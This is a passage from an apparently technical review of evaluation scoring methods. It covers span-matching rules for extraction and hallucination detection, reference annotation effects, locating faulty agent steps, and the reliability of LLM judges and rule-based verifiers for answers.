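- **Intersection over union (IoU)** is |r ∩ p| / |r ∪ p|, the shared characters as a share of all characters in either span. Here it is 22/26 = 0.85. Evaluators often count a match when the IoU reaches a threshold such as 0.5.
- **Any-overlap matching** counts a match if the spans share at least one character, so the score is 1.
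- **Proportional credit** gives each predicted span the share of its characters that lie in a reference span, and averages these shares to get precision. Recall is the same average taken over the reference spans. Here precision is 0.85, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.92.
- **Soft matching**, Han and colleagues' rule, counts a match if one span contains the other and their text similarity is above 0.5. When one string contains the other, this similarity equals character F1, so the pair matches.
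- **Span Coverage F1**, which Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, proposed, is based on containment. Its precision is the share of predicted spans that lie entirely inside a reference span, and its recall is the share of reference spans that contain at least one entire predicted span. "The" lies outside the reference, so the score is 0. With the two spans swapped, it would be 1.

The differences are larger for less accurate predictions. Suppose the text is "The University of Michigan hired her in 1998." and the reference is still "University of Michigan".

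| Rule | "The University of Michigan" | "Michigan" | "U" | The whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact span F1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Character F1 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| IoU | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Any overlap | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Proportional credit (F1) | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| Soft matching | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Any-overlap matching gives full credit to a system that marks everything, and Span Coverage F1 gives full credit to one that marks a single letter. Soft matching allows the longer span to be up to three times the length of the shorter one, which is enough for marking the whole sentence to pass.

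Character F1 and proportional credit give the same score for a single pair of spans but can differ when a text has several. Suppose a text has reference spans of 22 and 4 characters, and a system marks the long one perfectly but misses the short one. Character F1 is 0.92, because the system found 22 of 26 characters. Proportional credit gives 0.67, because the system found one of two spans. Character F1 therefore drops little when a system misses a short span, which matters when that span is a date or a dose.

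### Positions in generated text

Older extraction systems label each word of the input as inside or outside a span, so every prediction has a position. A generative model writes new text instead. For example, Han and colleagues prompt GPT-4 to list the names in a text as pairs of type and name, such as "miscellaneous" and "Mahindra International". The list omits each name's position in the text, so the evaluator has to recover it in one of three ways.

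With tagging, the model copies the whole text and puts markers around the relevant passage. This gives the passage's exact position if the copy is accurate, but copying a long text takes more tokens and the copy may differ from the original.

With indexing, the model gives the numbers of the first and last character or word. Language models read text in pieces that are often several characters long, so they count characters unreliably. They can also miscount larger units. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, number every turn of an agent's transcript and instruct the model to copy the turn number from the input rather than count the turns.

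With matching, the model quotes the passage and a program searches for the quotation in the text. Qiu and colleagues' prompt for factual texts therefore requires the model to copy the false segment verbatim, without the surrounding punctuation. The search fails if the model changes a letter, and it can return the wrong place if the same phrase occurs twice. Han and colleagues sorted GPT-4's errors by hand and found that 24 of 554 in a relation-extraction task, and none of 460 in an event-detection task, were spans that did not occur in the text. Failed quotations seem to be a small problem, but counting them as missing answers would confuse poor copying with a failure to find the passage.

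### Boundary errors in information extraction

Han and colleagues tested GPT-4 on extraction tasks in early 2024 and found that it tended to include articles, adjectives and quantities that the annotators had left out. They re-scored its answers with soft matching. The table shows five of their twelve comparisons, all without examples in the prompt. The last column gives the best published result for a system trained on that kind of data.

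| Task | GPT-4, strict F1 | GPT-4, soft F1 | Gain | Trained system, strict F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names in news | 72.30 | 74.29 | 1.99 | 94.6 |
| Names nested inside other names | 24.68 | 33.51 | 8.83 | 87.5 |
| Words that signal an event | 41.62 | 45.94 | 4.31 | 77.1 |
| Product features in reviews | 46.06 | 52.36 | 6.30 | 85.3 |
| Opinions about a given product feature | 56.57 | 73.07 | 16.50 | 82.2 |

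Soft matching closes almost two thirds of the gap between GPT-4 and the trained system for opinions, but less than a tenth for names in news. Boundary conventions therefore explain much of GPT-4's apparent weakness on the first task but little on the second. The two-thirds figure is probably somewhat too high, because Han and colleagues applied soft matching only to GPT-4. The trained systems would probably gain less from it, since they learned each dataset's boundary conventions from its training examples.

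Han and colleagues assumed that any span that passes the soft rule is acceptable, but their own list of boundary differences gives reason to doubt this. In that list, the rule passes "Australia" paired with "Western Australia", which is one of the country's states, and "application" paired with "application crash". It fails "war" paired with "move toward war", which they consider correct, because the similarity is only 0.33. A rule based on length cannot determine whether the extra words change the meaning.

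Boundary errors were also a minority in the manual error analysis. They made up 11.75% of GPT-4's errors on one review task, 10.47% on names in news, 5% on event words and none on relations. Spans that the annotators had not marked were more common, at 11.65% to 48.46% of errors. Han and colleagues suspected that many of these reflected poor annotation.

An evaluator can vary the strictness of scoring by changing a threshold on the IoU, and see how much the results depend on it. In *DAMASHA*, Sai Teja, Siva Gopala Krishna and colleagues (2025) did this for detectors that mark the machine-written parts of a text. They measured the share of reference spans for which some predicted span reached a given IoU.

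| Detector | IoU ≥ 0.3 | IoU ≥ 0.5 | IoU ≥ 0.7 | IoU ≥ 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their best model | 45.7% | 44.4% | 42.1% | 37.2% |
| Their simplest model | 32.0% | 20.0% | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| SeqXGPT, an earlier span detector | 31.5% | 27.3% | 22.8% | 15.0% |
| Binoculars, built to judge whole texts | 28.5% | 23.5% | 7.9% | 2.2% |

The last three detectors are within 4 points of each other at the loosest threshold, but at the strictest, SeqXGPT finds about seven times as many spans as either of the others. Binoculars had to score whole stretches of text, such as sentences, so it could not place a boundary inside one. The best model loses only 8.5 points between the loosest and strictest thresholds, so it usually places the boundaries well when it finds a span. Most of its failures are missed spans, which a more tolerant rule would not remove.

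The share of reference spans found is a form of recall, and it can look acceptable even when precision is very low. Only 0.5% of the simplest model's predicted spans reached an IoU of 0.3, presumably because the model broke the text into many fragments.

The choice of unit matters even more than the threshold. The best model labelled 98.28% of tokens correctly but found fewer than half of the spans. A likely reason is that long passages dominate the token count, but each counts as only one span, the same as a short passage.

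### Changing the reference annotators

*Same Output, Different Gold* (Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji, 2026) also measured the boundary problem, by keeping the scored output fixed and changing only the reference. It used a benchmark for finding personal information, such as names and phone numbers, in 24,939 customer-service texts in six languages. Two annotators, A and B, had independently labelled almost every text. Of these texts, 2,628 also had two candidate references, the one delivered with the benchmark and a new annotation by an expert.

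| Scored output | F1 against the delivered reference | F1 against the expert reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 91.62 | 86.67 | 4.95 |
| Annotator B | 88.79 | 86.79 | 2.00 |

Annotator A leads by 2.83 points under the delivered reference but trails by 0.12 under the expert reference. Sampling error is very unlikely to explain this 2.95-point change (95% confidence interval 1.97 to 3.87). In Hindi, A's lead of 3.97 points becomes a deficit of 1.30, although that deficit could be due to chance.

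Kulshreshtha and colleagues traced the difference to a default in the software that built the reference. When the annotators disagreed and no third person reviewed the text, the software kept annotator A's version in 98.7% of cases. This happened on 10.6% of all texts, so A was partly scored against their own work. The study scored human annotations, so it does not show how much a model's score would change. A benchmark with a neutral default would presumably be less sensitive, but a model trained on one annotator's habits could still gain an advantage in the same way.

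The two annotators agreed at an F1 of 79.6, or 82.2 if the type of information is ignored. When they chose the same boundaries, they chose the same type 96.7% of the time. Kulshreshtha and colleagues conclude that most disagreement was about boundaries, for example whether a title belongs to a name or a country code to a phone number. Their data only partly support this, because both of their scoring rules require identical boundaries and so can't distinguish a shifted span from one that an annotator missed. Character F1 or IoU on the same spans would have shown the difference.

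### Monitors that mark a false passage

Some monitors mark the exact words of an answer that are false or unsupported, so a person can check or correct them. Such errors are harder to annotate than names because they often have no clear boundaries. If an answer contains a false date, one annotator may mark the year, another the full date and a third the whole clause.

Mu-SHROOM, a test set for such monitors, keeps the markings of every annotator instead of merging them. Belikova and Rykov used its English part, which has 154 answers and 1,665 sets of markings, or about eleven per answer. They treated one annotator's markings as a prediction and built a reference from all the others, then repeated this for each annotator. They built the reference in two ways:

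- The majority reference contains the characters that more than half of the other annotators had marked.
- The union reference contains every character that at least one of them had marked.

| Rule | Score against the majority | Score against the union |
|---|---|---|
| Exact span F1 | 0.288 | 0.071 |
| Character F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 |
| IoU | 0.561 | 0.462 |
| Match at 80% of the reference and 40% of the prediction | 0.574 | 0.239 |
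| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 |

The fourth rule is adapted from a method for finding text in images. The overlap must cover at least 80% of the reference span and 40% of the predicted span, with extra provisions for split and merged spans.

An annotator doing the same task as the others gets an exact span F1 of only 0.288. A monitor that scores 0.3 could therefore be about as good as a person, although its exact span F1 alone would make it look like a failure. But 0.288 is not an upper limit. Kulshreshtha and colleagues point out about their own data that one inconsistent annotator can lower the agreement without limiting what a careful system can achieve. A monitor that learned to predict the majority view could do better than most individual annotators.

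The 0.071 deserves less weight because a union of about ten people's markings is wider than what almost any one of them marked, so building the reference this way makes identical boundaries rare. Belikova and Rykov use the two references to show how a wider reference changes the score under each rule, and do not present either reference as the truth.

Boundary differences also account for only part of the disagreement. Among 6,280 pairs of non-empty markings that differed, 22.3% had the same number of spans and differed only because one person's markings lay inside the other's. In the remaining pairs, the markings partly overlapped, lay in different places or had different numbers of spans. Some of these differences must be about which statement is false, and a scorer should still count those as disagreements.

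Span Coverage F1 was designed for the nested pairs. If the reference marks a region that contains the error, a monitor that marks a smaller part of that region has arguably done a better job and should not lose credit. This is why the score rises to 0.750 against the union, while the other scores fall. However, this tolerance can also give full credit to predictions that mark too little. In a stress test, Belikova and Rykov marked a single character inside every reference span. These predictions covered 3.1% of the reference characters on average and had an IoU of 0.031, but still got a Span Coverage F1 of 1. Belikova and Rykov therefore recommend reporting Span Coverage F1 together with character F1 or IoU.

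The recommendation matters for *ENOKI*, a hallucination detector that Rykov and Belikova also worked on (Rykov, Ionov and colleagues, 2026). ENOKI breaks an answer into small facts, each adding one piece of information to the last, and checks each against a source text. Suppose the answer is "Enoki is a mushroom cultivated in northern China" and the source gives the location only as China. The detector accepts that the mushroom is cultivated in China, rejects the added claim that this is in the north, and marks the single word "northern". If an annotator had marked "northern China", exact span F1 would be 0, character F1 0.73 and Span Coverage F1 1.

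Rykov and colleagues report that ENOKI beat the strongest earlier detector on Mu-SHROOM by 8.0 points of Span Coverage F1. ENOKI is designed to mark narrow spans, and Span Coverage F1 gives narrow spans full credit, so some of this lead may come from the choice of metric. Reporting an overlap score as well would show how much of each false passage the detector marked.

In the same work, Rykov and colleagues built a new test set and labelled it automatically. Two people then annotated 100 of its answers, and their agreement on individual characters was moderate (Cohen's kappa 0.580). The automatic labels matched the agreed human labels much better for whole sentences (F1 0.867) than for spans (F1 0.569). A detector tested on this set could therefore lose many points for differing from labels that people would also disagree with.

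### Synthetic errors with exact boundaries

Researchers can avoid disputes about boundaries by inserting the errors themselves. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) took human reviews of scientific papers, had a language model insert false statements about the papers, and recorded which passages were altered. They asked detectors to find these passages and scored the answers in two ways, by exact boundary match and by any overlap.

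| Detector | Exact span F1 | Overlap span F1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prompted | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.04 |

Prompted Qwen3-32B has the largest penalty for differing boundaries, and the same model after fine-tuning has the smallest. Among the prompted models in this table, Qwen3-32B ranks last under exact matching but ties for third with two other models under the overlap rule. Fine-tuning taught the model where the inserted errors tend to begin and end, much as it taught Llama 3 8B the boundaries of SQuAD's reference answers. But most of the improvement must have another cause, since fine-tuning also raised the overlap score from 0.50 to 0.90.

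The exact span F1 of 0.86 on *HalluPeer* is not comparable to the human score of 0.288 on Mu-SHROOM. The *HalluPeer* reference records an edit, so it has one correct boundary that a model can learn, whereas the errors in Mu-SHROOM arose naturally and people had to decide where they began.

### Matching by a language model

A judge can compare two marked passages by content and ignore small differences in their boundaries. Qiu and colleagues did this in HaluCheck, a benchmark in English and Chinese. For the part on factual texts, they altered names, numbers and other details in encyclopedia passages and answers to questions, then asked 14 models to quote and correct each false segment. Alibaba's Qwen3.5, acting as the judge, decided which quoted and reference spans referred to the same false content. For comparison, Qiu and colleagues also ran a simple program that counted any overlap as a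 match.

| Measure | Any overlap | Judge | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Span precision | 42.9 | 34.9 | 0.965 |
| Span recall | 48.6 | 41.5 | 0.975 |
| Span F1 | 44.4 | 36.8 | 0.967 |
| Share of located errors corrected properly | 62.6 | 47.1 | 0.645 |

The judge was stricter than the overlap rule, because two spans can share a word without referring to the same error. The two methods still ranked the models in nearly the same order for locating errors. A second judge, GLM-4.7, gave even lower scores, with an average F1 of 32.1 against Qwen3.5's 37.4, and its results correlated with Qwen3.5's at 0.989.

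The overlap program would therefore have been enough for a broad comparison of models, and it costs almost nothing to run. But the choice of scorer matters a great deal for a statement such as "the model locates 40% of errors". The correlations are also less impressive than they look, because the models' F1 scores under the judge ranged from about 17 to 73. With differences that large, two mediocre scorers could rank most of the models in the same order and still disagree about models with similar scores. Agreement between the two judges and the program also doesn't show that any of them is right.

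In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) had models describe each error in a sentence instead of marking a span. They argue that many errors have no unique span. In one example, a summary refers to "a record number of sales", but the source text gives a figure without calling it a record. An annotator could reasonably mark "record", "record number" or "record number of sales". The same summary claims that the police ordered a company to cease operations, when they allowed it to continue. If an annotator marks the whole phrase "ordered by the police to cease operations", a reader might think that somebody else gave the order, whereas a description can state exactly what is wrong.

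OpenAI's GPT-4o then acted as a judge, matching the models' descriptions with the reference descriptions. Compared with human annotators' matches on 140 examples, the judge's matches had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.92, so 5% of its matches were wrong and it missed 8% of the true ones. Because these errors partly cancel out, the judge counts about 97% (0.92/0.95) as many matches as a person would. If it was equally accurate on the full test set, the best model's measured F1 of 0.67 would correspond to about 0.69 under human matching.

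The result supports using a judge to match descriptions, but applying it directly to spans would be a stretch. A description explains what the annotator objected to, whereas a judge that sees only the word "record" has to infer it. One drawback of descriptions is that a program must locate the passage before it can highlight or delete it.

Even a perfect matching rule gives accurate scores only if the reference is complete. Peisakhovsky and colleagues took an existing dataset in which annotators had explained the errors in summaries, had a language model propose further errors, and checked each proposal by hand. This raised the number of known errors from 1,627 to 2,131. Of 500 summaries that the original annotators had considered free of errors, 128 contained at least one. Scored against the original annotations, a detector that found these errors would have lost precision for each of them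 under any matching rule.

### Locating the faulty step of an agent

A monitor for agents, which act over many steps, may have to identify the step at which a task went wrong. The unit is then a whole turn of the transcript, so scoring depends on which turn counts as the faulty one rather than on the exact edges of a phrase.

In an example from Qiu and colleagues' prompt for agent transcripts, a user asks for a flight from London to Paris. The agent searches for flights from London to Berlin in turn 1, the search tool returns a flight in turn 2, and the agent presents it as a flight to Paris in turn 3. In the reference, turn 1 is the root of the error and turn 3 is a consequence. A monitor that names turn 3 as the root gets no credit for location, although the statement in turn 3 is false and a user who saw the warning would not book the flight.

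Whether this strictness is justified depends on the monitor's purpose. A developer who wants to repair the agent needs to know about turn 1, because turn 3 would have been correct if the search had been correct. For a monitor that only has to stop the booking, a warning at turn 3 is early enough, though it would have been too late if the agent had booked the flight in turn 2. An evaluator could therefore accept any turn between the root and the first harmful action, and separately report how often the monitor identifies the exact root.

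To create test cases with a known root, Qiu and colleagues took real agent transcripts, altered one turn and adjusted the later turns to fit. They scored the location of the error as

root-turn accuracy = transcripts with the correct root turn / faulty transcripts that the model flagged.

The denominator leaves out the faulty transcripts that the model failed to flag, which can make a poor monitor look good. In Chinese, Qwen3-30B-A3B had the highest root-turn accuracy, at 68.07%, but its accuracy at telling faulty transcripts from sound ones was 46.05%, worse than random guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best at telling them apart, at 64.55%, but its root-turn accuracy was only 54.93%.

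Suppose one monitor flags 20% of faulty transcripts and identifies the right turn in 90% of those, while another flags 90% and identifies the right turn in 70% of those. The first has higher root-turn accuracy, but it identifies the right turn in only 18% of all faulty transcripts, compared with 63% for the second. This share of all faulty transcripts would be a better headline figure.

Strict matching also depends on the reference turn being right. When people checked a sample of HaluCheck's altered agent transcripts, they judged 92.19% of the alterations valid in English and 84.10% in Chinese, so about one in six of the Chinese references pointed to a turn that might not contain a real error. Natural errors are probably harder to label, because a vague plan may only become a clear mistake several turns later, and annotators can disagree about which turn was the first error. The models'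 accuracy at detecting faults in transcripts with natural errors had almost no correlation with their accuracy on HaluCheck's English transcripts (0.17), but their recall on the two sets was strongly correlated (0.87).

### When a small boundary error matters

Strict matching is most justified when a few characters carry the important information. Suppose a system extracts the runway from a written landing clearance, and the reference span is "runway 27L". At an airport with parallel runways, the L distinguishes the left one from the right one.

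| Predicted span | Practical effect | Exact span F1 | Character F1 | Span Coverage F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cleared to land runway 27L" | extra words, runway intact | 0 | 0.56 | 0 |
| "runway 27" | the runway is ambiguous | 0 | 0.95 | 1 |

Both tolerant rules give the dangerous answer the higher score. Exact matching rejects the harmless answer too, but it never accepts an answer that is missing part of the value. It is a reasonable choice where a false acceptance could cause an accident and a false rejection only requires a second look.

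An evaluator can reduce false rejections by scoring the critical value separately from the passage's boundaries. The scorer first uses an overlap rule to check whether the system found the right passage. It then extracts the critical value, here the runway's number and letter, and requires an exact match. Any remaining difference in boundaries can go into a separate score with little or no weight. The score then depends on the consequences of an error rather than its length, but someone has to list the critical values in advance. That is feasible for runways, doses and dates, but much harder for open-ended text.

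Whether a span is too wide or too narrow can also matter. In the customer-service texts that Kulshreshtha and colleagues studied, the purpose of marking a phone number might be to remove it before anyone else reads the text. A span that is too wide deletes a few harmless words, but one that is too narrow leaves digits visible. A suitable containment rule would therefore require the prediction to cover the whole reference, the reverse of Span Coverage F1. For a monitor that directs a reviewer to a false claim, a narrow span is usually fine because the reviewer will read the words around it.

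## Can scorers that compare meaning replace word matching?

Scorers that compare meaning can largely replace word matching for short answers with one correct meaning. Even a small recent language model, given the reference answer, agrees with human graders about as well as they agree with each other. Scorers that need less compute come close on some question sets and fail badly on others. The main reason to keep a rule-based scorer is that models are easier to fool, which matters most when the score is also used as a reward in training.

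### Longer lists of reference answers

The easiest fix is to keep word matching and add more references. In *Return of EM*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) used software to sort each reference into one of 19 types, such as person, date or quantity. They then prompted InstructGPT with eight worked examples for that type to write other forms of the reference, such as "2hrs and 18 mins" for "138 minutes". An answer passes if it contains the original reference or any of the new forms.

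Lee and colleagues tested this on human-graded answers from five systems, taken from *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*. The table shows how often each scorer gave the same mark as the human graders.

| Scorer | Natural Questions (%) | TriviaQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 38.8 | 34.3 |
| Containment, original references | 84.1 | 86.8 |
| Containment, list expanded without examples | 82.0 | 88.6 |
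| Containment, list expanded by answer type | 87.9 | 92.8 |
| Small trained classifier | 82.2 | 90.8 |
| InstructGPT as judge | 88.1 | 95.3 |

Most of the improvement comes from containment, which adds 45 points on Natural Questions even with the original list. Expanding the list by type adds another 4 points, but expanding it without examples makes the scorer slightly worse than it is with the original list.

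The expanded lists typically err by accepting a wrong date. For the reference "September 19, 2017", the model added "2017" to the list. That is reasonable for an answer that gives only the year, but under containment the wrong answer "September 5, 2017" also passes. Lee and colleagues examined 50 answers that the original list had judged correctly and the expanded list had misjudged. The expansion was at fault in 47, mostly because of dates, and the human label was wrong in the other three. The worked examples had encouraged this error by listing "2009" as another form of "January 12, 2009". An evaluator could avoid it by requiring an exact match for the shortened forms and allowing containment only for the full ones.

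Containment also accepts "not Paris" when the reference is "Paris", but such answers seem to be rare when a model is trying to answer. In a check of 100 answers to science questions, only two wrong answers contained the reference, and both listed several candidates. A model would presumably list candidates more often if it gained from doing so.

Expanding the list for Natural Questions had a one-time cost of $1.93, while the InstructGPT judge cost about $0.50 for each system it graded, so the list is cheaper from the fourth system onwards. Each of the list's marks can also be explained, whereas the judge accepted "Jack Nicklaus" for "Gary Player" for no apparent reason. The judge was more accurate on individual answers, but the list expanded by type reproduced the human ranking of the five systems on both datasets, and the judge did not.

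### Small trained classifiers

A classifier can learn from examples, instead of a list, which answers are equivalent. Bulian and colleagues trained the small classifier in the table above from BERT, a small 2018 language model, using their human ratings of SQuAD answers. Given the question, the reference and the new answer, it estimates whether the two answers are equivalent. On Natural Questions, its judgments matched people's for 93.5% of answers from a system that writes a few words, but only 73.6% of answers from GPT-3.5, which writes sentences.

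It did much worse on ROPES questions, which describe a situation and often ask which of two things is larger, earlier or more likely. In *CFMatch*, Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024) graded 1,688 ROPES answers by hand.

| Scorer | Marks that differ from human grading | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 102 | 6% |
| Token F1, threshold 0.3 | 303 | 18% |
| Token F1, threshold 0.5 | 51 | 3% |
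| Token F1, threshold 0.7 | 100 | 6% |
| Classifier trained on SQuAD | 702 | 42% |

The classifier accepted "less" for "more", "Thursday" for "Wednesday" and "planet B" for "planet A". Substitutions like these were probably uncommon among the SQuAD pairs it had learned from, where the rejected answers were often longer or shorter than the reference. Token F1 did well here, but only at the right threshold, and finding that threshold requires grading some of the answers first.

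Li and colleagues responded with CFMatch, a much smaller classifier of under one megabyte. It combines token F1 with logistic regression, a simple statistical model that adds up weighted features of the text. They wrote rules for acceptable answers, based mainly on those of quiz competitions, and had GPT-4 generate 4,234 training examples from them. On a set of answers graded by quiz experts, CFMatch came closest to the experts' verdicts, ahead of a BERT classifier retrained on the same examples. However, GPT-4 often wrongly treated "2008-2010" and "2010" as equivalent in the training data. Having GPT-4 check its own verdicts removed some of these mistakes, but the classifier will have learned from the rest.

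### Embedding similarity and entailment

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and a model learns to give similar embeddings to texts that occur in similar contexts. To compare two answers, a scorer usually computes the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. This lets the scorer match many paraphrases that share no words, such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction".

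But words that appear in similar contexts can be different answers. "Wednesday" and "Thursday" appear in almost the same sentences, so their embeddings are close, but one cannot replace the other as the day of a meeting. Li and colleagues found that the SQuAD classifier made most of its errors on such pairs. A high average similarity between a model's answers and the references therefore shows that the answers are on topic. If the word overlap is very low, the answers may be good paraphrases or they may be wrong, and we cannot tell which from these two scores.

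Natural language inference is more suitable because it tests whether one statement must be true if another is. A scorer first combines the question with each answer to form a statement, such as "The treaty was signed on July 4, 1960" or "The treaty was signed in 1960". The first entails the second, but not the reverse. If the model's answer must entail the reference, the scorer accepts extra detail but rejects vaguer answers and hedges like "Paris or London", which does not entail "Paris". Requiring entailment in both directions also rejects correct answers that are more detailed than the reference. The choice of direction therefore determines which answers count as correct, and the scorer still depends on a trained model to recognise entailment.

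### What a single right-or-wrong mark hides

Any of these scorers needs a policy for partly correct answers. The rules in *CFMatch* show how many separate decisions this involves. The examples below are from that paper, slightly shortened.

| Issue | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Other names | "Katherine Maria Mulgrew" for "Kate Mulgrew" | "Department of Mobile Vehicles" for "DMV" |
| Numbers | "1945" for "Sep 2, 1945", if the question asks for the year | "18 feet" for "16-20 feet" |
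| Less detail | "Alexander Fleming" for "Scottish physician Alexander Fleming" | "The Late Show" for "The Late Late Show with James Corden" |
| More detail | "August 3, 2009" for "2009" | "beetle and formicidae" for "beetle" |
| Similar wording | "Solar energy from sun" for "Solar radiation from sun" | "group B" for "group A" |
| Answers missing from the list | "2022" for "2015, 2017", as years in which a team won | – |

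A further rule rejects irrelevant and inaccurate answers.

The rejected answers all score 0, but they are wrong in different ways. "18 feet" is a possible height for a giraffe, and its only fault is that it isn't a range. "Beetle and formicidae" names the right insect family but adds a wrong one, the ants. "Group B" is the opposite of the truth. Two models with the same accuracy could therefore pose different risks to a user if one model's rejected answers are mostly vague and the other's are mostly false.

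A graded scale like Sekharan and colleagues' keeps some of this information, but it measures vagueness and falsehood on the same scale, and somebody has to decide how many points to deduct for each. Recording the type of error next to the mark avoids that decision. This adds little work if a language model is already grading the answers, though somebody should check whether the model assigns error types as reliably as it assigns marks.

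### Language models that see the reference

LLM judges are the most expensive scorers in common use, and how well they work depends heavily on whether they are given the reference answer. A judge that has the reference only needs to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. Otherwise it has to work out the answer itself, and if it can't, it has to rely mostly on how convincing the solution looks.

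In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured the difference on hard problems from MATH, a set of school competition problems. They took the correct marks from Math-Verify and reported Scott's π, which has the same formula as Cohen's kappa but estimates chance agreement from both graders' pooled marks.

| Grading method | Scott's π |
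|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters), with the reference | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters), with the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3, without the reference | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, each option judged separately | 0.43 |
| Multiple choice, all options shown | 0.26 |

A 1.7-billion-parameter model given the reference answer thus did far better than a model almost 400 times larger without it. Multiple choice is a poor measure of free answering because a model can often pick the right option without being able to produce it. In a separate experiment on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with ten options, a small model learned to choose the right option 41% of the time without seeing the question.

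Mathematical answers are relatively easy for a judge to grade, so Chandak and colleagues also graded answers from four leading models by hand on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The human graders could use web search and spent more than a minute on each answer. Judges given the reference answer agreed with the human graders nearly as well as two humans agreed with each other, and the larger judges matched that level. Leading models that judged without the reference did clearly worse, and over 80% of their errors were wrong answers marked as correct.

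Two other checks had similar results. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o compare 1,000 answers in mathematics and general science with reference answers, and it agreed with two human annotators at a kappa of 0.93. The judge in *On the Tip of the Tongue* disagreed with a human on 7% of answers, and was nearly always stricter when they disagreed.

These results apply to questions with a single correct answer. Chandak and colleagues removed every question that had several correct answers or that people could not answer without the options, which cut the datasets by more than half. If a question has several correct answers, a judge given only one of them will reject the others, just as a word matcher would. The human graders also relied on the reference answer, so if it was wrong, they and the judge would have made the same mistake and still agreed.

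Even with a good reference, a judge can be unreliable. The judging protocol in *Causal Memory Policy* accepted up to 65% of non-answers. Chandak and colleagues found that matching by a language model became reliable only with recent models, so results from 2023 are weak evidence of how well a judge can perform now.

Cost is now a weak objection to using judges in evaluation. Chandak and colleagues found that testing 17 models with free-text answers and a judge cost no more in total than testing them with multiple choice. The models wrote longer responses when given options, because they often solved the problem and then went through each option, while the judge's short comparisons added little to the cost. Three different judges produced very similar rankings, and there was no sign that a judge favoured its own answers. But the test gave models no incentive to exploit the judge, for instance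 by giving several answers at once.

### Rules and models on mathematical answers

In mathematics, a rule-based verifier such as Math-Verify can often prove that two answers are equal, which makes it a stronger alternative to an LLM judge than word matching is. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared such a verifier with an LLM verifier on 500 answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave to MATH problems.

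| Verifier | False rejections | False acceptances | Effect on reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 52 | 0 | 10.4 points too low |
| LLM | 81 | 168 | 17.4 points too high |

One of the rule's false rejections concerned the probability that exactly four of seven islands have treasure. The reference was 448/15625 and the model answered 0.028672, which is the same number, but the rule required a fraction. The LLM verifier accepted a response that restated a sum incorrectly and then printed a long series of empty answer boxes.

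The LLM verifier gave the wrong mark to 249 of the 500 answers, about as many as a coin toss would. Its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections partly cancel in the average, so the reported accuracy is off by only 17 points. However, as Cai and colleagues describe it, the verifier receives the problem and the solution but not the reference, which the rule does have, so this is not a fair test of reference-based judging. The result is consistent with other evidence that judges without a reference err mostly by accepting wrong answers.

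The number of correct answers the rules reject depends on the program and the problems. Huang and colleagues tested three widely used verifiers on answers from a strong open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The table shows the share of correct answers each verifier accepted.

| Verifier | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL, mostly string matching | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
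| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

At least 98% of the answers that each of the three rule-based verifiers accepted were correct. Huang and colleagues report an average recall of 86% for rule-based verifiers on the four mathematical sets, but that figure is for the simplest program. The other two average 92% and 93%, so a developer who picks one of them avoids about half of the false rejections. Outside mathematics, all three are too strict to use alone.

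The verifiers also rejected correct answers more often when they came from stronger models, because those models solve harder problems, whose answers tend to be more complex. One reference answer used compact notation for the number of ways to choose four corners of a polygon, and the model wrote out the equivalent product. Another reference answer was π/4, and the model answered 45°.

Model-based scorers can do worse than rule-based programs on difficult formats. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) compared scorers on 750 answers to problems chosen because they are hard to check. The best rule-based program accepted 68.4% of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. A language model trained to verify answers accepted 49.5% of the correct ones and 6.3% of the wrong ones. A reward model, which scores solutions without a reference answer, accepted 91.7% of the correct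 answers at its loosest setting, but also 46.4% of the wrong ones.

### A rule followed by a judge

Rules rarely accept wrong answers, so an evaluator can apply the rule first and use a judge only on the answers the rule rejects. Whether this helps depends on the judge's accuracy on those answers.

Suppose the rule accepts no wrong answers, and the judge rechecks the answers the rule rejects. Overturning a rejection removes a marking error if the answer is correct and adds one if it is wrong, so the combination makes fewer errors than the rule alone if more than half of the overturned rejections are correct answers. The combination can't do worse than the judge alone, because it only replaces the judge's verdict on answers that are certainly correct.

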